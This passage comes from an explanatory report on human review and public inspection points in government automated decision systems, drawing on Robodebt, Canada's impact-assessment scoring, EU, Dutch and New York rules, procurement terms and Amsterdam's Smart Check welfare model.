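# Human Checkpoints and Public Inspection Points in Government AI Systems

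## What checkpoints are and where they can sit

Governments use software to work out who qualifies for a benefit, how many hours of home care a disabled person gets, which permit applications succeed and whom to investigate. An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person or supplies a score or recommendation used in making one. The agency is the public body that uses the system and is responsible for the result.

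The software can be very simple. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, counts machine-learning models and chatbots as AI, along with programs that match records between two databases or add up points under fixed rules. It groups them together because they fail in similar ways. A programmer mistranslates a rule into code, or the data contain an error that a caseworker would have spotted, and the mistake reaches thousands of people who struggle to contest it. The report acknowledges that some specialists would rather treat fixed-rule programs separately. The broad definition is more useful here because it covers Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used arithmetic no harder than division and whose failure a public inquiry documented at length.

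### Deciding and advising

A system decides when its output takes effect without an official's agreement. It advises when an official formally makes the decision with help from the output, which is called decision support. Many systems fall in between. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee chapter, lists five roles for software: making the decision, making an interim assessment, recommending a decision, guiding an official through the facts and the law, and automating part of the fact-finding.

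Only the first job is deciding in the strict sense, but any of the others can settle a case if the official cannot independently check the output. Lawyers therefore ask whether human involvement is meaningful, which requires the official to have the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different result. The roles can also be reversed, as in Australian aged care, where human assessors collect the data and a tool works out the funding class, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

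### One system from proposal to shutdown

In an invented example, a city agency pays a rent allowance to households below an income limit. The law adds a couple's incomes together but counts flatmates separately. The software the agency will use adds up the income of everyone at an address, so it will refuse flatmates who qualify.

The first stage is need, when applications are piling up and a manager proposes software. If asked at this point how they tell a couple from two flatmates, the caseworkers will explain that they phone to check. The second stage is purchase. The agency invites bids, picks a vendor and signs a contract, which determines whether the agency may read the rules in the code and who pays to change them. During building and testing, staff run old applications through the program and compare the results with decisions they made by hand. They can find the flatmate error this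 way if the sample includes shared flats. At approval, a named official signs off on the launch, or a council votes on it.

Once the system is in use, it proposes refusing a flatmate the allowance. A reviewer, the official who checks the output in an individual case, can override the refusal by replacing it with a different decision. If the reviewer lets the refusal stand, the applicant can appeal and win, but this gets the allowance for only one person and leaves the rule unchanged. During monitoring, an analyst might notice that most successful appeals involve shared addresses. At retirement, the agency switches the software off and has to decide whether to reopen past refusals, which by then include many wrong decisions caused by an error that one conversation at the start would have exposed.

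### Five properties of a checkpoint

A human checkpoint is a fixed point where a named person or body must examine a system or a case and has a stated power to change or stop it. A manager glancing at a dashboard does not count, because no rule requires it. A public inspection point is a fixed point where people outside the agency can see, question or vote on a system. A council hearing before launch can be both if the council has the power to reject the system.

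Five properties tell one checkpoint from another:

1. What triggers it. This can be a contract signature, every case, refusals only, or a complaint.
2. Who acts: a caseworker, a lawyer, a minister, a tribunal, a panel of benefit recipients.
3. What they see. A reviewer may get a bare score, or the score together with the file. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to have the raw information that the applicant supplied as well as the software's reading of it.
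4. What they may do: advise, delay, change or stop. Powers come in degrees, and an agency might let staff overrule a care level entirely or only move it by a set margin.
5. What record remains. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that many government systems store no trace of the rules and data behind an output, and warns that "you cannot review what you do not record and explain".

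A weakness in one property can cancel strength in another. A minister with full power to stop a system is little use as a check if the briefing leaves out important information. Well-informed bodies with no power are also common. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that if an oversight body that recipients can join cannot approve or reject a system, it should at least be able to obtain information from the agency and its contractors.

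### The narrow view and the wide view

On the narrow view of human oversight, a person takes part in each decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe three versions. The person may look at a finished output and keep or change it, may use the output as one tool in making up their own mind, or may feed information to the software and leave the final determination to it. The wide view brings people in throughout a system's life, including at the point where the agency could still choose not to automate. Their own list of moments for human input is a wide one:

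- how the benefit programme works now, and how recipients want it to work
- analysis of the problem and of possible solutions
- procurement
- building, testing and evaluation
- the interval between the finished product and formal approval
- deployment and continuing monitoring

Elsewhere they extend the list to include the system's retirement. At every step they want input from policy, technical and front-line staff and from the people whose cases the system will handle, and they want to keep open the question of whether AI suits the problem.

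Their best argument for the wide view is the example of a hypothetical tool that regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need. Under the narrow view, front-line staff must catch and correct the error case by case, and reviewers often accept wrong advice from a machine. Under the wide view, someone with authority over the tool corrects it once. Recipients also know things that staff do not. For example, they can tell at once when the software has matched them to someone else's record.

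The main objection is cost. Agencies usually automate to save money, and the two authors concede that proper oversight will probably reduce the savings, especially if recipients are to get pay, interpreters and technical help for taking part. They also concede that little research shows what oversight should look like in practice, so their recommendations rest largely on policy expertise and experience of challenging bad systems. Andrews also questions human review at any stage, because the people on review panels are seldom those the system affects and often lack the training or resources to do the job. The wide view rests more on reasoning than on measurement, but Robodebt is strong evidence for it, because the scheme kept producing unlawful debts after officials restored a human check.

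### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a programme that Australia's Department of Human Services used to claim back welfare payments from 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated it. The Commission's overview, in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains the method and gives the figures.

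Australian law tied a person's benefit to what they actually earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only what employers reported, which was often a single total for the year. The department's software compared that total with the income the person had declared and, if the two differed, told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not account for the gap, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the period. Where the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the department treated the difference as an overpayment and demanded it back, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

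In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she claims benefits and truthfully declares no income. The software spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. It therefore wrongly attributes A$1,000 of undeclared income to each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and she receives a demand for money she does not owe.

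The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax data only started an inquiry. Each year compliance officers took the roughly 20,000 files with the largest and most likely overpayments, read them, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply exact pay details. Robodebt removed the officer from most cases and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with five-year-old payslips. The designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

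The first target was 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, starting as many reviews each week as it had previously done in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

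The lack of an officer explains only part of the failure. In a manual version that ran in 2015, staff handled the cases and still raised debts from the tax data when people did not respond. In early 2017, after a public outcry, the minister restored a manual step before any calculation by averaging. The Attorney-General's Department records that averaging was still used in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debts over the following three financial years. The rule itself was unlawful, so the debts were unlawful even when a caseworker applied it carefully.

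Several bodies were in a position to question the rule itself, and each lacked something:

- Cabinet's expenditure committee could have stopped the scheme on 25 March 2015, but it did not see the essential fact. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal in front of ministers left averaging out and stated that the way of assessing income would not change.
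- The 2015 pilot was a test with no effective reader. About 60 per cent of the people in it never responded, which meant that averaging would become the normal outcome. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, and a manager held it back.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. Officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then supplied it with a false explanation. The Ombudsman's report accepted that the system followed the law, and ministers went on citing it in the scheme's defence.
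- The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to federal decisions, cancelled some debts because an average cannot prove what anyone earned. It could change only the case before it. The department corrected those cases and carried on averaging in the rest, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. No checkpoint fully protects against officials who lie, but a duty to attach the legal advice to the proposal would have made the first deception much harder.

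Two recipients took the department to the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on them. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

Two recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme deal directly with automation. Recommendation 17.1 asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, under which people would have a clear route to review, departmental websites would explain in plain language that a process is automated and how it works, and independent experts would be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 asks it to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness as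 well as fairness, bias and ease of use. Neither recommendation covers the proposal stage, where Robodebt first went wrong. The Commission dealt with that stage separately, under the budget process, where it called for proposals to include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation.

The Australian Government accepted every recommendation outright or in principle. The recommendations on the framework and the auditor asked the government only to consider them, and iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that it would. iTnews later reported a federal move towards regulation, but no framework was in force on 7 September 2026, when an independent member of parliament introduced a bill to create one, as Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) explains. The legal scholar Terry Carney had ruled against Robodebt debts, but the department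 disregarded his rulings. His *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

### Checkpoint forms at each stage

Every stage leaves room for a check by officials and for a view in from outside.

| Stage | Human checkpoint | Public inspection point |
|---|---|---|
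| Need | A lawyer confirms that the law allows the method; an official studies likely harms and may reject the idea | Recipients and advocates comment on the proposal |
| Purchase | A purchasing officer refuses contracts that hide the rules or bar changes | The agency publishes the tender and contract |
| Building and testing | Caseworkers compare outputs with hand-worked cases and can send the software back | Recipients try out the screens and letters; the agency publishes test results |
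| Approval | A named official signs or refuses the launch | A hearing, a comment period or a council vote |
| Use | A reviewer examines a case and may override the output | A public list of systems; a notice telling the person that software played a part |
| Appeal | A tribunal replaces the decision | The tribunal publishes its rulings |
| Monitoring | A senior official tracks overrides and appeals and may suspend the system | Outside auditors publish their findings |
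| Retirement | An official orders the shutdown and decides which past cases to reopen | The agency publishes its reasons and tells affected people about refunds |

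## Impact assessments before a system is built

Dropping a bad system costs an agency least before anyone has written the code. An impact assessment is a structured study that the agency carries out at this stage to find out whom the system would affect and how badly it could harm them. If the assessment is compulsory, a named official has to answer set questions, and the answers are kept on record. This makes it harder to leave out an awkward fact, as officials did in the Robodebt proposal.

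### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has required an impact assessment for new systems since April 2020. The requirement is in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which is an internal policy, not a statute. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how departments spend money and run their services.

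According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. Within those institutions, it covers software that only advises an official, programs that run on fixed rules, and pilots whose outputs affect real people. It does not cover software that only automates a calculation or applies a rule spelled out in legislation, such as a minimum age of 18.

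That last exclusion could let a system like Robodebt avoid assessment. Averaging income involves only simple division, so a department might have believed it was automating a calculation and skipped the assessment. The better reading is that averaging replaced an officer's judgment about what a person had earned, which would bring it within the directive. But the department itself initially decides whether the directive applies.

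A department within the scope fills in an online form. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last modified in May 2026, the form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce that risk. The team answers them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the score still fits the system it built.

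The early questions address whether to automate at all. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a team must give its motive (a backlog, lower costs, better decisions) and state whether it considered a process without automation and whether the project needs new legal authority. It must also choose the consequence of not deploying the system. Every option except "other" is a loss (no service, slow service, high costs, lower quality or missed targets), so a team that thinks little would change has to write that in.

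The score then takes four steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score. The maximum is 169, made up of 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm, 8 for the type of decision, 52 for its impact on people and 55 for the data.
2. Add up the mitigation points. The maximum is 77, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as audit trails, data checks, privacy protection and a process for appeals.
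3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15 per cent from the raw impact score. Otherwise leave the raw score alone. The result is the current score.
4. Express the current score as a percentage of 169 and read off the level. Level I (little or no impact) runs from 0 to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50, Level III (high) from 51 to 75 and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100.

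Oddly, the weights allow data to add more points than impact on people. A project with the maximum score for project details, decision type and impact, and zero in every other area, would have 82 points, or 48.5 per cent, and would land in Level II. Few real systems would score zero on data and software, but the example shows how much the level depends on technical features rather than on the harm a wrong decision does. The instructions also tell a team that does not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score, so an unknown risk is scored as if it were the lowest risk.

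### What each level requires

The level determines the safeguards. The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The table follows the draft amendments in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024). The final version numbers some clauses differently, so details may differ, but both the draft and the 2023 text before it require a human to decide at Level III.

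| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | Notice also directs people to a published explanation of the system | Same as Level III |
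| Explanation | General account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is a senior official responsible for a programme, and a deputy head runs a whole department. At Levels I and II, people take part in quality assurance and can override the software, but nobody has to look at a case before the decision takes effect. At Levels III and IV, a person must also review the output for accuracy and appropriateness.

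Even a project that scored all 169 points could go ahead if ministers on the Treasury Board approved it. The questionnaire determines who must approve a system but has no power to stop one, so the human checkpoint, as this report uses the term, is the approval that follows rather than the questionnaire itself.

### How mitigation removes the human decision

Suppose a Canadian federal department ran the rent allowance from the earlier invented example and proposed software to grant or refuse it. The team assigns 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 6 for the algorithm, 8 for the decision, 30 for impact and 30 for data. The raw impact score is 95, or 56.2 per cent of 169. This places the system at Level III, so an official must make the final decision in every case.

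The team then completes the mitigation section. The project has an audit trail, a privacy assessment, data checks and an appeals process, and it earns 62 points out of 77, or 80.5 per cent. This qualifies it for a 15 per cent deduction, which lowers its score from 95 to 80.75, or 47.8 per cent of 169, and the project drops to Level II. The software may now refuse the flatmates without an official's agreement. With 61 mitigation points (79.2 per cent), the project would have received no deduction, and an official would still have had to agree to the refusal.

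The deduction sensibly gives departments a reason to invest in safeguards, and an appeals process or an audit trail does reduce the harm a wrong refusal causes. But the refusal is as serious as before, and the tenant has lost the one safeguard that operates before the money stops. The deduction can also remove safeguards at each of the other boundaries.

| Raw impact score | Level without deduction | Level with deduction | Among the duties that lapse |
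|---|---|---|---|
| 44 to 49 | II | I | Peer review; individual reasons for a refusal |
| 87 to 99 | III | II | Final decision by a human; approval by the deputy head |
| 129 to 149 | IV | III | Second peer reviewer; approval by the Treasury Board |

(The published ranges leave gaps between the levels. A raw score of 85 or 86, for example, comes out between 50 and 51 per cent, and a raw score of 150 or 151 comes out between 75 and 76 per cent after the deduction.)

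The deduction is easier to get than it should be, for two reasons. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consults nobody can still score 87 per cent by earning the other 67. And at the design stage, a team can answer the consultation questions by saying whom it plans to engage. It doesn't have to report whom it did engage until the second assessment, after it has designed the system around the lower level.

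### The European assessment and its new dates

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. High-risk is a legal category that includes systems for assessing eligibility for public benefits. In the assessment, which is not scored, the organization describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific harms they face. It also describes its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. Article 14 requires the system's maker to make human oversight possible.

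The agency then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, fairly calls the result a "supervisor-facing document". A public authority must enter only a summary of the findings in an EU database, and entries for police, migration and border systems go into a part that the public cannot open. Article 27 does not require the agency to wait for the regulator's approval or to end the project if the findings are bad.

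Many agencies already carry out a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reports that the rights assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it during the Act's 2026 revision. However, the final text lets agencies cross-refer to their data protection assessment, and EDRi warns that this could narrow the rights assessment to data protection risks. A privacy review could have passed Robodebt, because it covers whether the department may use tax records and keeps them safe, while the scheme's central fault was the arithmetic it did with them.

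Agencies do not have to do any of this yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year's revision, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives this date, and most government decisions about people that count as high-risk belong here.
- 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

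The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) explains that the Act does not apply to an Annex III system in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly or public authorities use it. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, another law firm's briefing, puts the compliance deadline for public authorities at 2 August 2030 under the Commission's proposal. Under that deadline, a benefits agency that launched a system in 2026 would have almost four years before the high-risk duties applied.

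The delay at least gives agencies time to learn what makes a good assessment. The European Commission was still preparing the guidelines and template for the rights assessment when it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025.

### The Dutch and New York versions

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021, comes closer to addressing whether a system should exist. It is a script for a discussion among people from different professions, such as lawyers, data specialists and the officials who run the programme. They first discuss why the agency wants an algorithm, then the data and the algorithm itself, then how staff will use the output.

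The last part deals with fundamental rights. The team identifies the right at stake and any specific legislation, judges how seriously the system would infringe the right, and states the system's aim. It then asks whether the system would achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive method would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the infringement. The team can reject the system at any of these last three steps. Canada's form also asks about alternatives, but a team that gives a poor answer can still proceed to a score.

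The assessment lacks authority because no general statute compels Dutch agencies to use it, publish it or follow its conclusion. In its report on a series of pilots, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended exploring how to align the assessment with Article 27 and clarifying how it relates to the other assessments that agencies face. It also recommended that agencies coordinate, especially municipalities that use the same algorithm. Coordination would save work, but each municipality should still check the algorithm against its own population and procedures, since the same score can do more harm where staff follow it automatically.

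New York State's LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, originally went further. It required state agencies to assess automated decision systems before use and at least every two years afterwards. The people responsible for human review had to sign the assessment, and the governor and legislative leaders received it. If an assessment showed discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system. Amendments in early 2025 largely replaced these requirements with disclosure, so a rent-allowance program, for example, would no longer need an assessment under the act. Agencies now list the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the state's technology office keeps an inventory of AI systems.

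| | Who signs | Who reads it | Published? | Does a bad result stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Assistant deputy minister | Peer reviewers from Level II; Treasury Board at Level IV | Yes, before launch | No, but the approving official or body may refuse |
| EU, Article 27 | The agency; the article names no official | Market surveillance authority | Summary only, with exceptions | No |
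| Netherlands | No signatory fixed by law | The team and the agency's managers | If the agency chooses | No, though the team may advise against it |
| New York, 2024 text | Those responsible for human review | Governor and legislative leaders | Yes, with redactions | Yes, if it finds bias |
| New York, as amended | No general assessment | Readers of the lists and inventory | Lists of tools only | No |

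Even New York's original rule stopped a system only for bias, not for error. Robodebt's averaging, for example, would have been wrong for anyone with uneven earnings, whatever group they belonged to.

### What assessments have done in practice

Canada has the longest public record of assessments for government algorithms. In August 2024 the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned a single department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, although the directive covers about 97 institutions. The department may automate more because it handles so many applications, or other departments may not be publishing their assessments. A complete list of systems would show which explanation is right, but the first federal AI register, from November 2025, drew partly on the published assessments, so it is a poor independent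 check on what they miss.

The quality of the assessments seems to have improved. Officials told the World Privacy Forum that IT departments often ran the early ones, and that the results got better when lawyers and subject specialists joined in. The officials were judging their own work, but their account is plausible because a programmer has little basis for scoring how a refused visa affects someone's rights.

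Before the 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision Making, a department could start using a system and publish its impact assessment later. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had a section on this timing problem under challenges and risks, and consultation slides from the same review proposed making departments release assessments before a system went live. The 2023 version adopted that rule. There is no good measure of how many departments had published assessments after launch, or how many months after.

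Research on other kinds of impact assessment suggests that they are often done late. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, found several studies that criticized assessments for coming after the key policy decisions, though few recorded dates. In one study, some health impact assessments never reached the decision-makers because they were not finished in time. None of these studies dealt with algorithms, but people running a software project have the same incentive to settle the plan first and fill in the form afterwards, and a contract with a vendor makes the plan harder to undo.

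Canada's published records don't show how often an assessment ends a project. Departments must publish the final assessment, which they complete shortly before launch, so a project cancelled during design never reaches the required publication stage. Some departments publish earlier. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers a prototype assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases, which was still in design and scored Level 2. If every department published this early and recorded what became of each project, researchers could count the cancellations.

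Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. They regard the organisation's response to the evidence as the most important question about these assessments. Their case also shows that the public may learn about a system from a newspaper before the assessors have finished, since a front-page article broke the news of the pilot during the assessment.

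### Agencies that grade themselves

One objection to all these schemes is that the agency that wants the system also assesses it. In Canada, agencies have a strong incentive to score their systems low, because a lower score means fewer duties and a more junior approver. Someone who had worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that departments had looked for a standard they needed to meet and that nobody had developed one. Two honest teams could therefore give different answers about the same system, and a team that wants a low score has plenty of room to choose answers that produce one. Defenders of the assessments point to peer review, publication and outside approval as safeguards.

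Peer review can catch a department's misunderstanding of its own system. The draft of the 2025 amendments extended the review to cover the assessment and supporting documents, so the reviewer can challenge the score as well as the system. But under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department contacts and selects the reviewers, and a contractor it pays can qualify. Level I systems need no peer review, and the department's own answers determine whether a system is at Level I. A department that wrongly scores its system at Level I can therefore avoid outside review of that score.

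Publication fills some of that gap, because anyone can read the answers and check the sums. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps prioritise claims work, produced under an older version of the form, lists a raw impact score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a result of Level 1. That level required no peer review or notice, so the published document was an outsider's main chance to notice a mistake. But a reader who finds one has no right to a reply, and the final version can appear after the department has spent most of the money.

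Outside approval is the strongest of the three replies, but it covers the fewest systems. Only Level IV projects go to the Treasury Board for approval, and a project needs a raw score of at least 129 to reach that level, or 152 if it earns the deduction. Under the draft amendments, departments with lower-level projects would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system complies but would not have to wait for its consent. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, would go further and require agencies to get public approval before they use a system.

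Canada could fix the worst of this without creating a new institution. The Secretariat could act as an outside check on the score of every project that the deduction moves down a level, since the incentive to shade an answer is greatest in those projects. Better still, it could let mitigation reduce the paperwork but never remove the requirement for a human decision, because even a good appeals process helps the tenant only after the rent has gone unpaid.

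## Contracts, testing and the decision to launch

An agency can promise audits, explanations and human review in an impact assessment. If it buys the software, it can keep those promises only when the contract guarantees the records and access they require. A reviewer cannot check a refusal if the program kept no record of its reasons, and an auditor cannot examine code that the vendor will not disclose. The agency has the most bargaining power while several firms are still bidding. After it signs, it has one supplier, which can charge extra for the records and access or refuse to provide them.

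### What the contract has to secure

To find out why its software refuses flatmates, the city in the rent-allowance example would need documentation of the rule for adding up income, and logs of what went into the program and what came out for each applicant. It would also need test access, so that staff could run two invented flatmates through the program and check the result. If an outside auditor does this work, the contract has to let the city share the material. The city also needs notice of changes, because an update can bring back an error that was already fixed. To leave the vendor, it needs its data in a usable format and enough knowledge to pay the allowance some other way.

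*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum also known as M-25-22, lists terms for US federal agencies to put in such contracts. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and operate.

| Right | Later checkpoint that needs it | What M-25-22 asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Review of cases, explanations, appeals | Encouraged; for high-impact uses, agencies must tell bidders what they will have to document |
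| Logs of individual outputs | Appeals, audit | No specific term |
| Test access | Approval to launch, monitoring | Required |
| Outside audit | Audit | No specific term |
| Notice of changes | Monitoring | Agencies should consider it |
| Exit | Retirement | Required protection against dependence on one vendor, such as portable data and models |

The terms on testing are the firmest. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use data it has defined, as close as possible to real cases. The vendor should not have access to this data, because it could tune the software to pass. But the agency may also let the vendor run the tests, as long as the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce, "if practicable".

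The terms do much less for people outside the agency. They forbid clauses that stop officials from disclosing test results internally, but not clauses that keep those results from the public. The rules apply to contracts from tenders issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts only when the agency extends them after that date.

OMB also told the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing body, to build an online library of model clauses and negotiated prices. Only federal executive agencies can open it. The library saves them from drafting every contract from scratch, but a state benefits office cannot copy wording from it, and an outsider cannot check a signed contract against it.

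Where an agency lacks these rights, a vendor's claim to trade secrets can block most later checks. The reviewer sees a refusal without a reason, the tribunal cannot find out which rule produced it, and the auditor has to study the program from outside. Secrecy can also cover the contract. In Denmark, the company NNIT develops fraud-control algorithms for the body that runs the welfare authority's systems. When researchers asked about the contract, NNIT cited confidentiality obligations and gave no details, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. NNIT also disclosed nothing about any human rights checks it had made before taking the work. Outsiders therefore could not learn from the company whether the Danish authorities had secured a right to inspect what they bought.

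An agency can do some testing without access to a system's code, models or data. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the companion memorandum known as M-25-21, tells agencies in this position to query the system and observe the outputs, or to send the vendor test data and get results back. Such testing would expose the flatmate error if a tester thought of inventing two flatmates, but it is a poor way to find a rule that nobody suspects.

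Agencies also need the time and competence to use good contract terms. Without them, a right to documentation is of little use. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, interviewed 11 people who had worked on Dutch public-sector algorithms. One adviser described a municipality that had hired an outside company to build its model, which left a "quite complex" web of data and suppliers. A manager on another project did not know whether governments and municipalities had the time and competence to understand the model fully.

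### What to test before launch

The cheapest test is back-testing, which compares the program's answers with past decisions. It harms nobody, but it treats those decisions as correct. If caseworkers were unfair to one group, a program that copies their decisions scores well.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who built or managed machine-learning systems for governments in five countries. One of them, at a regional police department, worked on a model to predict car accidents from 40 million records, very few of which involved a crash. The model looked almost 100 per cent accurate, which pleased senior managers, but only a fifth of the accidents it predicted were real. Similarly, if 3 in 100 welfare applications are fraudulent, software that flags no applications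 is right 97 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore count wrong flags and missed cases separately, and do so for each group of people the system might treat differently.

In a shadow run, the software scores live applications while staff decide them as before, without seeing the scores. This shows whether a model that worked on old data still works on new applicants, and it allows a fair comparison with the staff. It cannot show how staff will behave once they have the scores. The agency needs a limited pilot to learn that, with officials acting on the output for a small number of people over a fixed period. A pilot can harm people, so the agency should write down beforehand which results would end the project.

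### What a small sample can hide

Test results for a single group are often based on few people. Suppose a test includes 200 members of a minority whose applications are all correct, and the software flags 16 of them, or 8 per cent. The standard error is the square root of 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200, which is 0.019. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 4 to 12 per cent.

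Comparing two groups is even harder. If the software wrongly flags 12 per cent of 200 people in a second group, that is 4 points above the first group's 8 per cent, but the margin of error on the gap is almost 6 points either way. The second group's true rate could be anywhere from 2 points lower than the first group's to 10 points higher, so a report of "no significant difference" would be accurate but almost useless. At these rates, each group would need about 430 people for the margin to be smaller than the 4-point gap.

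Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, because precision improves with the square root of the sample size. An agency that serves few members of some group should run the shadow test for longer, since waiting for more cases at that stage does not harm applicants.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did nearly everything that advocates of careful testing recommend when it developed Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud. The city began designing it in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. It resigned over the affair in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam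 spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model.

Under the old process, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of them and save €2.4 million a year.

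The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model that is easier to interpret than most. It used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, to produce a risk score, and any application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation. The developers left out gender and nationality. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice the investigators had. The training data was also unrepresentative. Staff had marked more than half of those cases as worth investigating, whereas the old process flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits.

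The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists several assessments, including the Dutch rights assessment, which covers whether a less intrusive method would be enough.

The Participation Council, a clients' council that advised the city on welfare, disagreed. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. Staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and returned for two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected that using year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory. The developers removed age and some other variables and carried on.

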